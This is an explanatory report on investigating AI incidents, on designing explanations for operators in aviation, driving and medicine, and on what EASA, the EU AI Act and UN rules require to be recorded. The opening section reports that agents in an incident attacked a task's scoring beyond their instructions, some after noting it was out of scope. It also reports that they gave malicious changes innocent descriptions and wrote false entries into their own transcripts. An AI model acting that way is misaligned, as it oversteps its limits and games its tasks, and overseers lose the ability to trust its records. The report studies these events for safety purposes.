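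The agents' earlier behaviour supports METR and Redwood's conclusion better than the table does. Before the attack, most message board activity was about ways to make an answer look legitimate. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others about the scoring. This would make little sense if their main goal had been to get answers.

The investigators also asked whether the agents had recognised that the attack exceeded their instructions. AI readers searched between 10 and 30 transcripts and found strong evidence that agents often had. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Such a remark is more convincing than silence because it counts against the agent. It suggests that these agents understood the limits of the task and chose to exceed them, so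 stating the limits more clearly might achieve little.

Findings that something was rare deserve less confidence. A search for agents that considered alerting a human produced ten results. Between three and six were genuine, and none of those agents alerted a human. Agents rarely wrote about deceiving people, although some gave malicious changes innocent descriptions. Wijk and colleagues say their search could have missed stronger examples, especially if there were only a few. Chen's results are another reason for caution, since an agent might deceive someone without writing about it.

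### What the investigators could not see

Some of the record was missing. When an agent's computer environment crashed and restarted, its transcript lost the most recent activity, and other transcripts ended early. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control over the server that they might have been able to alter the board. The investigators found no successful alterations and consider them unlikely.

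The false entries in the transcripts show that an agent can interfere with the evidence of its own behaviour. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They argue that if any agent had gone on to falsify records extensively and undetectably, they would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate difficulty. That argument is fair, but it depends on having found most of the attempts. A developer could reduce the problem by keeping a second record on a system that the agents can't reach.

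OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training in May and a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report and limited direct quotations from chains of thought to 30, although the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the removals did not affect their conclusions. They also admit they considered that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

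Ezell's three categories show where these limits mattered most:

| Category | What the two reports establish | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents | Whether this training led to the attack |
| Contextual factors | Some tasks were impossible, and the agents shared a server through which they could communicate | How many agents would have joined without these conditions |
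| Cognitive errors | Agents expected a scoring check that did not exist, and some continued after recognising that the attack was out of bounds | How often they would make the same decisions again |

The investigators could have tested the role of impossible tasks with fairly little work, using only a list of which agent had which task and no further transcripts. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Suppose 35% of all the agents had impossible tasks, but 90% of those on the message board did. An agent with an impossible task would then have been about 17 times as likely to join the board as one with a solvable task: (0.90 ÷ 0.35) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.65).

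The system factors are harder to test. According to OpenAI, the main model was trained while agents were already using an improvised message board and had unintended access to the internet. Training may have rewarded the behaviour that later caused the incident. But the origins of the behaviour were outside the investigators' remit, and OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from their report.

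METR has argued that independent investigators should examine questions such as whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

It would also require the model, which the investigators would need to find out how often an agent joined the attack in repeated runs, to test whether it still joined after a message was deleted, and to use attribution graphs to look for influences that the chain of thought left out. OpenAI has kept the model's weights in restricted storage, so someone with access to them and to the transcripts could still attempt these experiments.

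## What explanation helps an operator

A driver on a motorway may have two seconds to take in an explanation, whereas the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days on site to work out why OpenAI's agents had acted as they did. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through eight words in two seconds. In that time, a car at 30 metres a second travels 60 metres, nearly the 64 metres it would need to stop if it braked at 7 metres per second squared.

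Air traffic controllers usually have more time. An airliner at 450 knots flies only a quarter of a nautical mile in two seconds, and software can detect a *conflict*, a predicted loss of the required distance between two aircraft, several minutes ahead. But the controller may have twenty other aircraft to watch. In both jobs, an explanation is worth the time only if it helps the operator decide whether to follow the system in that case.

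### Too much trust and too little

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in automation as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in an uncertain situation where the person is vulnerable. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) still uses this definition. Calibrated trust avoids two opposite errors, which Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named in 1997. *Misuse*, also called *overreliance*, is relying on automation when one should not, as did the drivers in the BlueCruise crashes, who had stopped watching the road. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when a controller ignores a correct conflict alert because the last ten were false.

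An explanation can push people towards misuse and still appear to help. Let *a* be the share of the system's advice that is correct, *r* the share of cases with correct advice in which the operator decides correctly, and *s* the same share for wrong advice. Then

overall accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × s

If the system is right 90% of the time, and its operators decide correctly in 95% of cases with good advice (*r*) and 50% of cases with bad advice (*s*), their overall accuracy is 90.5%. A persuasive explanation that raises *r* to 98% and lowers *s* to 30% would increase overall accuracy to 91.2%, but the operators would catch only three in ten wrong recommendations instead of five. If a wrong recommendation can cause a collision, the gain in overall accuracy does not justify the extra missed errors. Reporting only overall accuracy would make the explanation look like a success.

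### EASA's five attributes

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the explanations engineers need to understand a model from *operational explainability*, which gives the people using a system understandable information about how it reached its results. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 articles and found a similar division, with developers wanting to know about a model's internal operations and end users about its results and behaviour.

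EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which anticipates future rules and isn't yet definitive guidance, proposes five attributes for operational explanations. An invented advisory shows what each attribute requires. Two airliners, BLU12 and RED47, are flying at 450 knots at the same altitude on paths that cross at a right angle. In six minutes they are due to pass 3 nautical miles apart, but the minimum is 5. The software displays: "Turn BLU12 right 10°. Passes 8.5 miles behind RED47, not 3."

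| Attribute | What EASA asks for | In the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | A clear and unambiguous form | It names the aircraft, the direction and the angle |
| Relevance | Information the user can use to judge whether the advice is appropriate | It gives the other aircraft and both distances |
| Level of abstraction | Detail suited to the task, the situation and the user's expertise | One line, with a comparison of other manoeuvres on request |
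| Timeliness | Delivery at a time that suits the urgency and the user's needs | It appears with the advice, while minutes remain |
| Validity | A valid explanation for each relevant output | RED47 was in fact the reason for the turn |

Timely explanation can begin in training, before the system makes a decision. EASA uses the term *latent explainability* for knowledge from training that lets users work out why a system did something. A controller who already knows that the software prefers to send one aircraft behind another needs less explanation on the screen. EASA also accepts that an explanation may be of no use during a time-critical event and can come afterwards. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an experimental agent, Mallard, with a display designed for reviewing decisions after the event. Controllers and instructors can move along a timeline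 that links each conflict to the strategy the agent chose and the resulting changes of plan.

In its advice on the level of abstraction, EASA suggests that users who trust a system might accept less detail, while users with low trust might request more. That describes what users want, but a controller who trusts the software too much has the greatest need for evidence against it. Giving trusting users less detail could therefore make their overreliance worse. EASA does recognise that an explanation should sometimes reduce trust, for instance when it reports a malfunction.

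Validity is the attribute closest to faithfulness, and the only one of the five for which EASA suggests no way of showing compliance. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a simulation of British airspace for testing AI agents, would establish validity by having people assess how well the agents plan. An experienced controller can judge whether a plan is sensible, but she can't tell from the plan whether the displayed reason produced it. If the software turned BLU12 because of a third aircraft, GRN8, but displayed RED47 as the reason because it was nearer, the advisory would still look reasonable.

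Engineers could test for this before the system enters service by deleting RED47 from recorded scenes and rerunning the software. If the software still advises the turn, either the explanation is wrong or the turn had more than one sufficient cause.

### What, why and what next

A common way to decide what belongs on the display is the *situation awareness-based agent transparency* model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. It adapts the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of how people keep track of a situation: they perceive what is there, understand what it means and predict what will happen. The model has three corresponding levels:

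1. What the agent is doing and trying to achieve: it wants to turn BLU12 right by 10°.
2. Why: on their present paths, BLU12 and RED47 will pass too close.
3. What it expects next, and how uncertain it is: they will pass 8.5 miles apart if RED47 keeps its present speed and heading.

The condition at the end of the third level may be the most useful part. If the controller is about to tell RED47 to turn, she knows at once that the advice will no longer apply.

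In 2016 Mercado, Chen and others tested the model with people directing simulated unmanned vehicles. An agent recommended plans, and its first choice was wrong in three of eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Participants performed better when the display showed more levels, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. This is good evidence that the extra levels can help, at least when operators know something the agent doesn't and have only a few plans to compare.

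The third level can become a burden as traffic increases. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two agents run a simulated sector. Hawk, which follows rules, marked the aircraft that posed a risk to the selected one. Falcon, which optimises the paths of many aircraft together, marked the relevant aircraft and also drew its plans for them. The controllers valued the complete plans but found Falcon harder to interpret, and one said it was "a lot to interpret".

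Hawk's simpler display let the controllers diagnose a fault. Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster and would gain just one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers judged that Hawk was being far too cautious. The same display didn't help them understand why Hawk kept giving headings to another aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. The findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part. They observed the controllers' comments and did not measure whether the displays led to better decisions.

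The controllers also judged the agents by professional standards. They might still distrust an agent that kept aircraft safely apart and was easy to follow if it acted later than a good controller would. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues measured something similar with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Their simulator showed the advised heading alone, with a diagram of which headings would cause a conflict, or with the diagram and a sentence of text. They also varied whether the advice matched the individual controller's habits, the group's habits or neither. How closely the advice matched the controllers' own habits affected whether they accepted it and how far they agreed with it.

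This makes acceptance a poor measure of calibrated trust. A controller may accept bad advice that matches her own habits and reject better advice that doesn't. Westin and colleagues expected transparency to matter most when the software's solution differed from the controller's, because she then has to find out which solution leaves something out.

### Confidence figures and operating limits

A confidence figure is about the shortest explanation that a system can give. It is *well calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right, so that 90% of the advisories marked "90%" are correct. Engineers can measure the mismatch by sorting outputs into bands of similar confidence and calculating

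calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of outputs in band b and N is the total. Imagine software that shows 95% on 1,000 advisories, of which 800 are correct. Its calibration error is 15 percentage points. A controller would expect 50 wrong advisories and get 200. If she has decided to double-check only those below 90%, she will check none of them. In this case she would have been safer with no figure at all, because the display directed her attention away from the errors. The high-confidence "attentive" rating in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash was probably an error of this kind.

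Neural networks often give badly calibrated confidence scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this in a network that judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. They corrected it with *isotonic regression*, which fits a curve relating the network's raw scores to its results on separate examples, with the constraint that the curve never falls as the score rises. On their 50 beer reviews, the network then made one error among the 25 it was most confident about and seven among the other 25. A reader who knew this could concentrate on the second group.

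Good calibration alone would not have helped the reader. The network was right on 84% of the reviews, so a display that always showed "84%" would have been perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which reviews to check.

The correction also holds only for inputs like those the engineers used to make it. If a camera network learned its confidence scores in dry weather, a score of 95% may be much less reliable in snow. The score can stay high even after the system has left its *operational design domain*, the conditions under which it is meant to work. EASA therefore expects developers to monitor both the operating conditions and the confidence of the output. It also wants users to have procedures for responding to either monitor, and to be alerted to unsafe conditions in time to correct them. For the controller, "Wind outside tested range: check distances yourself" would be more useful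 than a confidence score that drops from 95% to 80%, because she would know what to do.

Such warnings can themselves lead to disuse if too many are false. Consider a monitor that detects 99% of the minutes a system spends outside its domain and gives a false warning in 1% of the others. If the system is outside its domain for one minute in every 1,000, the monitor will produce about ten false warnings for each genuine one, and operators would soon learn that most warnings are false. For even half of the warnings to be genuine, the developer would have to cut the false-warning rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

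### Explanations and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations add anything to a confidence figure. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people worked under each condition. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. For the reviews, one type of explanation used LIME to highlight the most influential words. For the logic questions, a person wrote the explanations.

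On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. When people saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. When the researchers also highlighted words supporting the recommendation, accuracy was 88%, not a significant difference. They found the same pattern on the other two tasks.

Explanations changed people's behaviour in a way the averages did not show. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so *r* went up and *s* went down. Better explanations did not solve this. For the reviews, a member of the research team picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, but accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers also tried showing the argument for the other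 answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often, but they did not necessarily choose the right answer instead.

Book reviews were an exception, where explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's errors were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each answer whether it was correct. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and relied on it less.

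In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. After two cases without AI, each clinician saw three with a standard model's predictions and three with those of a deliberately biased model. About half also saw a heat map of the X-ray, called a saliency map. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

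| Model | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered about two points of the clinicians' lost accuracy, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Even a 7.2-point gain would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

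The heat maps did contain a clue to the bias. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a news article from the same university, that one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and that the maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. An expert on neural networks might have inferred that the model was estimating age. A busy doctor had to notice that the coloured area was in the wrong place, work out what it meant and discount the prediction. The sentence "This model predicts pneumonia in most patients over 80" would probably have been more useful, but a heat map can't express it, and the developer would have to discover the fault before writing it.

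Other work on medical images has found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review also covers a study in which 118 people preferred counterfactual explanations to LIME's for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts, and their preference does not show that counterfactuals lead to better decisions.

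### What the combined results suggest

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

g = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference. That does not prove that no explanation works, since the experiments varied widely and good explanations could have cancelled out bad ones.

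The relative skill of the person and the AI did matter. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule advice.

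A newer analysis by the same researchers is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents did most of the searching, reading and calculation. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

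The change could mean that written explanations from language models are easier to use than highlighted words. But people can also gain by simply accepting a better AI's answers, and a convincing explanation would encourage them to do so. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and warn that studies with explanations may differ in other ways from those without. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. The result justifies controlled experiments on explanations written by language models, but it is too weak to justify using them in a control room.

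### Advice that an operator can check

The most plausible reason some explanations succeed and others fail is that only some make wrong advice quicker to detect. In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by having people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people relied less on wrong answers if the explanation made the suggested route easy to check. Explanations that took as much effort to check as solving the maze did little to reduce this reliance.

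Controllers watching Hawk could check the problem it identified with the faster aircraft by doing one subtraction. Participants directing unmanned vehicles could compare the agent's reasons with what they knew of the commander's intentions. A highlighted word in a beer review supports the AI's answer but doesn't show what the rest of the review contains, and a coloured patch on an X-ray can't show whether the patient has pneumonia. To check either recommendation, the person has to do most of the original task again.

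The controller also needs independent information to check an advisory quickly. If the software and the controller's screen use the same faulty position for RED47, the advisory will appear correct. EASA says an explanation could include the source of the data, and the risk of a shared fault is a good reason to show it when a second source is available.

A driver with two seconds to react can't check much, however well designed the display. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a study in which people agreed more on the need for an explanation in near-crashes and emergencies than in ordinary driving, but emergencies leave the least time to read one. Training can provide the explanation beforehand. In another study they cite, drivers trained to use an automated system reacted faster than untrained drivers when they had to take over, and their trust better matched the system's abilities. Training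 could teach drivers that the car often fails to detect stopped vehicles at night, so that they know to be alert on a dark motorway and the display only needs to show "Brake now" in an emergency.

*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) finds that air traffic controllers continuously assess how much they can trust their colleagues, institutions and tools, and it recommends training them in the strengths and limitations of AI agents. This training has to be repeated when the software changes, because a controller who has learned that version 4 is too cautious about overtaking aircraft may dismiss a correct warning from version 5.

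Developers need to include wrong advice when they test an explanation, and to report *r* and *s* separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, as its researchers acknowledge. An explanation that led clinicians to accept all advice would therefore have scored well.

Even a test that includes wrong advice may make operators look more vigilant than they will be at work. In Jabbour's study, half the AI predictions that clinicians saw came from a biased model, and Bansal's AI was wrong on about one review in six. A controller whose software is wrong once in 10,000 advisories may see no error for months, and by then she may have stopped checking. To measure whether this happens, developers would have to put the controllers who will rely on the system through long simulations with very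 few errors.

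## What laws and standards require to be recorded and explained

EASA's rules for AI build on the practice of fitting large airliners with crash-protected recorders, which began long before airliners used machine learning. The agency's concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, sets objectives for companies that want approval for an AI system. Most objectives have an anticipated *means of compliance*, a way of meeting the objective that EASA expects to accept. Nine of the objectives concern the explanations and records that engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need.

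### EASA's nine objectives

| Objective | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone besides the end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each of them needs explained |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document explanation methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | Make the system indicate its confidence in its output |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain |
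| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the promised performance |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays within set limits |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring |
| EXP-09 | Provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |

EASA expects three groups to use the recorded data. Airlines and control centres use the data to check the safety of daily operations, and developers look for problems such as inputs drifting from what they assumed. Accident investigators reconstruct what happened, and only this use needs a crash-protected recorder. It covers official safety investigations but not judicial inquiries.

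For these investigations, the record should be good enough to:

1. reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs;
2. identify when communication or cooperation between the system and its user broke down, if necessary from voice recordings or images of the workstation;
3. identify any unexpected behaviour that helps to explain the accident.

The data must survive for long periods without power. On an aircraft, they must also survive the crash, and investigators need a way to find the memory and read it if it is damaged. The company should supply the tools and documents needed to convert the data into a form people can analyse. If a similar rule had applied to cars, the NTSB would not have had to rely on Ford to decrypt the BlueCruise data.

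Suppose a controller follows the advice to turn BLU12 and the aircraft still comes too close to another. The record would contain the positions and speeds the software received, the advisory, the time it appeared and the controller's response. Investigators could see at once whether the software had used a wrong position for RED47. But if the displayed reason was wrong, the record would contain the same error, and investigators would have to rerun the software, removing one aircraft at a time, to find it.

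They could do so only if the inputs were complete enough for replay. EASA asks for an accurate reconstruction of the input sequence but does not define "accurate". The missing definition hardly matters when the inputs are a few dozen aircraft positions, but the developer of a network that reads camera images could take "accurate" to allow a small compressed video, which would not be enough for exact replay. EASA also does not ask for the system's internal state in this part of the paper.

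### Explanation methods under a separate objective

EASA covers explanation methods in EXP-03 and recording requirements in EXP-09. It gives examples of methods but doesn't require any of them. Engineers might explain a model as a whole by finding the images that most strongly activate parts of it. They might explain a single output with a saliency map or a simple local approximation of the model, as LIME does.

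EASA names safety investigators among the people who need a deep understanding of the system. But EXP-02 requires explanation methods to meet only the needs of development and learning assurance, EASA's term for checking that a model learned properly from suitable data. These include finding leftover bias and showing that the model has no unintended behaviour. A company could therefore meet both objectives with a good recorder and an explanation method that works well in the laboratory but that nobody has tried on the unusual inputs of an accident.

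There is a similar gap when a company moves an approved model to new hardware. EASA expects the company to revisit confidence, monitoring and recording. It expects no change to the explanation methods, so the company can rely on its earlier documents for those. Yet rounding differences between chips could change a close decision. The company should therefore check an explanation method on the version that was flying before using it in an investigation.

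EXP-08 adds the monitoring results to the data recorded for everyday safety monitoring, which don't need crash protection. A company may use one recorder for everything, but if it uses two, it should copy the confidence values and out-of-range warnings to the protected one. Otherwise, a crash might destroy the evidence that the system had left its tested conditions.

### The 2025 proposal and the 2026 draft

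The concept paper is not binding, but EASA can write parts of it into *special conditions*, which are requirements for a single certification project. According to its 2023 roadmap, EASA was already doing this with the first two papers.

In November 2025 EASA began to turn the guidance into general rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* calls the notice the first step of a longer rulemaking task. EASA explains in *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article from Halldale, that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records to support oversight and investigations.

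Two of EASA's proposed limits would make accidents easier to investigate. The first would bar systems from learning in service, so the model would change only in documented updates. Without this limit, investigators would need a copy of the weights from the moment of the accident. The second would initially restrict how critical a function AI may perform, which should reduce the number of accidents in which an AI system's decision is the only thing to explain.

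The proposal is still a draft. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA intends to amend rules including those on pilots' and controllers' licences, air traffic management and aerodromes. Until those rules are amended, the general specifications will not be firmly established in the rules that airlines and aircraft makers have to follow.

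EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also adds advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent. An absent user can't notice that something is wrong or describe it afterwards, so the recorded data become the main evidence, as they were for the empty car that hit Molly.

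### What the EU AI Act covers directly

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its main duties to *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as in emergency patient triage or as safety components in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. Others are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product. The Act as adopted in 2024 includes medical devices among these products.

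For cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to the law of each sector. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes the articles on logging, information for users and human oversight. Articles 107 and 109 do the same for motor vehicles. Section 2 does not include the minimum period for keeping logs or the duty to report serious incidents, so those requirements have to come from aviation and vehicle law.

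The division has odd results. If the traffic lights where Molly crossed used AI as a safety component, the Act's logging duty would apply directly to the lights but not to the car. The high-risk duties would probably not apply to the hospital's drug-ordering agent at all, because reordering stock is not on the list of high-risk uses and the software is unlikely to count as a medical device.

### Logging, oversight and serious incidents

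Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its use by the *deployer*, the organisation that operates it. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

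The Act has no such list for safety components. A log for the traffic lights could contain every sensor reading behind every change of signal, or only faults and shutdowns, and a developer could argue that either was enough. Unless technical standards settle the matter, the Act guarantees investigators a log but specifies little about what it must contain.

Under Article 19 of the EU AI Act, the provider (usually the developer) must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Deployers have a similar duty for the logs they control. Six months is long enough if somebody suspects the software soon after an accident, but it may be too short if a pattern emerges only after several similar accidents, because the provider or deployer may by then have lawfully deleted the logs from the first.

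Article 13 covers explanation most directly. A deployer must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and how to collect and read the logs. They must also describe any technical ability to explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a developer whose system has no such ability does not have to describe one.

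Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Awareness may not be enough, because the clinicians in Jabbour's study could see clues to the model's bias and still followed the model's advice.

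Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authorities once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, but within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. The provider may send an incomplete report first. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting system for deaths and injuries.

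After reporting, the provider has to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system during that investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the closest the Act comes to protecting the ability to replay a decision. However, the provider could inform the authorities and install an update the same day, so the rule would be stronger if it also required the provider to keep a copy of the deployed model.

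Article 73 also obliges a developer to ask whether the system contributed to the incident. That question is too narrow for an engineer, who needs to know which condition, if different, would have prevented the incident. According to the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, guidance on reporting serious incidents was still in preparation.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the Act's original text, which William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) reproduces. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty to report incidents in practice follows the same dates, because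 it concerns only high-risk systems. An earlier draft from the Council of the EU shows that the law was also meant to amend the basic aviation regulation.

People affected by a decision may also have a right to an explanation. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) traces such rights to both the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. These rights are better suited to decisions such as refusing a loan than to collisions. Article 86 of the AI Act excludes critical infrastructure, so a cyclist injured because of faulty traffic lights could not use it to ask why the lights changed.

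### The recorder in UN Regulation 157

Vehicle law already contains a binding rule on recording automated driving. UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while the person in the driver's seat may attend to something else. It came into force in 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, later raised to 130 km/h. Each car needs a *data storage system for automated driving*, which records events such as:

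- the system switching on or off, including when the driver overrides it;
- a request for the driver to take over, with the reason;
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre;
- a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, such as stopping when the driver does not respond;
- a severe failure of the system or the car;
- a detected collision.

Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within one second. If several entries share a time, the recorder must show their order. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version and retrieve the data after a severe impact.

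These data can establish who was driving, which may decide who is liable, but they show very little about why the car acted as it did. In Tempe, such a recorder would have shown that the software was driving, that the operator took the wheel and that a collision followed. It would not have stored the changing labels the software gave Herzberg or the paths it predicted for her, and a clock accurate to one second could not have timed the label changes 1.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact. The car's ordinary event data recorder, which stores speed and braking, would have helped with the timing but would not have stored the labels.

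The regulation binds carmakers only in countries that adopt it, and the United States is not part of the agreement behind it. It also does not cover systems such as BlueCruise, which require the driver to keep watching the road. The NTSB aims to close that gap for American cars with its 2026 recommendations on crash data.

### Newer UN rules on automated driving

The UN body that writes vehicle regulations has since worked on broader rules for all automated driving systems, including those in driverless cars. A working party approved a draft in January 2026, ahead of a vote planned for June. A new UN regulation enters into force about six months after adoption, so these rules could not bind manufacturers before the end of 2026.

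The draft relies less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. A manufacturer would have to run a *safety management system*, its procedures for finding and controlling risks. It would also have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is safe enough. Authorities would audit both and test the car on tracks and roads. Once the cars were in service, the manufacturer would have to monitor them and report safety-related events. The draft still requires data recording.

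A safety case explains a system before anything goes wrong. In the Molly example, the manufacturer might have claimed in its safety case that the car recognises pedestrians at dusk in time to stop, and cited tests. An investigator could compare that claim with the crash and check whether any of the tests included dark clothing. This would often reveal the faulty assumption faster than examining the network. But the safety case describes how the manufacturer expects the car to behave in general, so an investigator can't use it to establish what the software registered on the evening of the crash.

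Reports from cars in service could show whether the same failure is happening elsewhere, but only if the manufacturer recognises near misses. If a car doesn't detect a child, it may not record that it nearly hit her.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels

IEEE 7001, which the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, is a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. Its definition of transparency requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, which comes close to faithfulness. It sets transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses.

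For users, level 1 requires written material such as instructions and example scenarios, and level 2 requires interactive training. At level 3, users can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4 they can also ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. At level 5, the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts to their needs.

For accident investigators, the lower levels cover recordings of what the system received and did, and the highest levels add its decisions and the reasons for them. A belief-desire-intention agent, like the one designed for the nuclear-store rover, could provide those reasons by recording the belief that triggered each plan. An end-to-end network would need a separate method to produce reasons, and the developer would have to show that they were faithful to how the network reached its decisions.

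A higher level is not necessarily safer. A driver with two seconds to react may gain more from training at level 2 than from continuous explanations at level 5. The standard is useful because a buyer or regulator can specify a different level for each group. A hospital could, for example, sign a contract that binds its supplier to level 2 for nurses and level 5 for investigators.

### Why regulators don't prescribe a method

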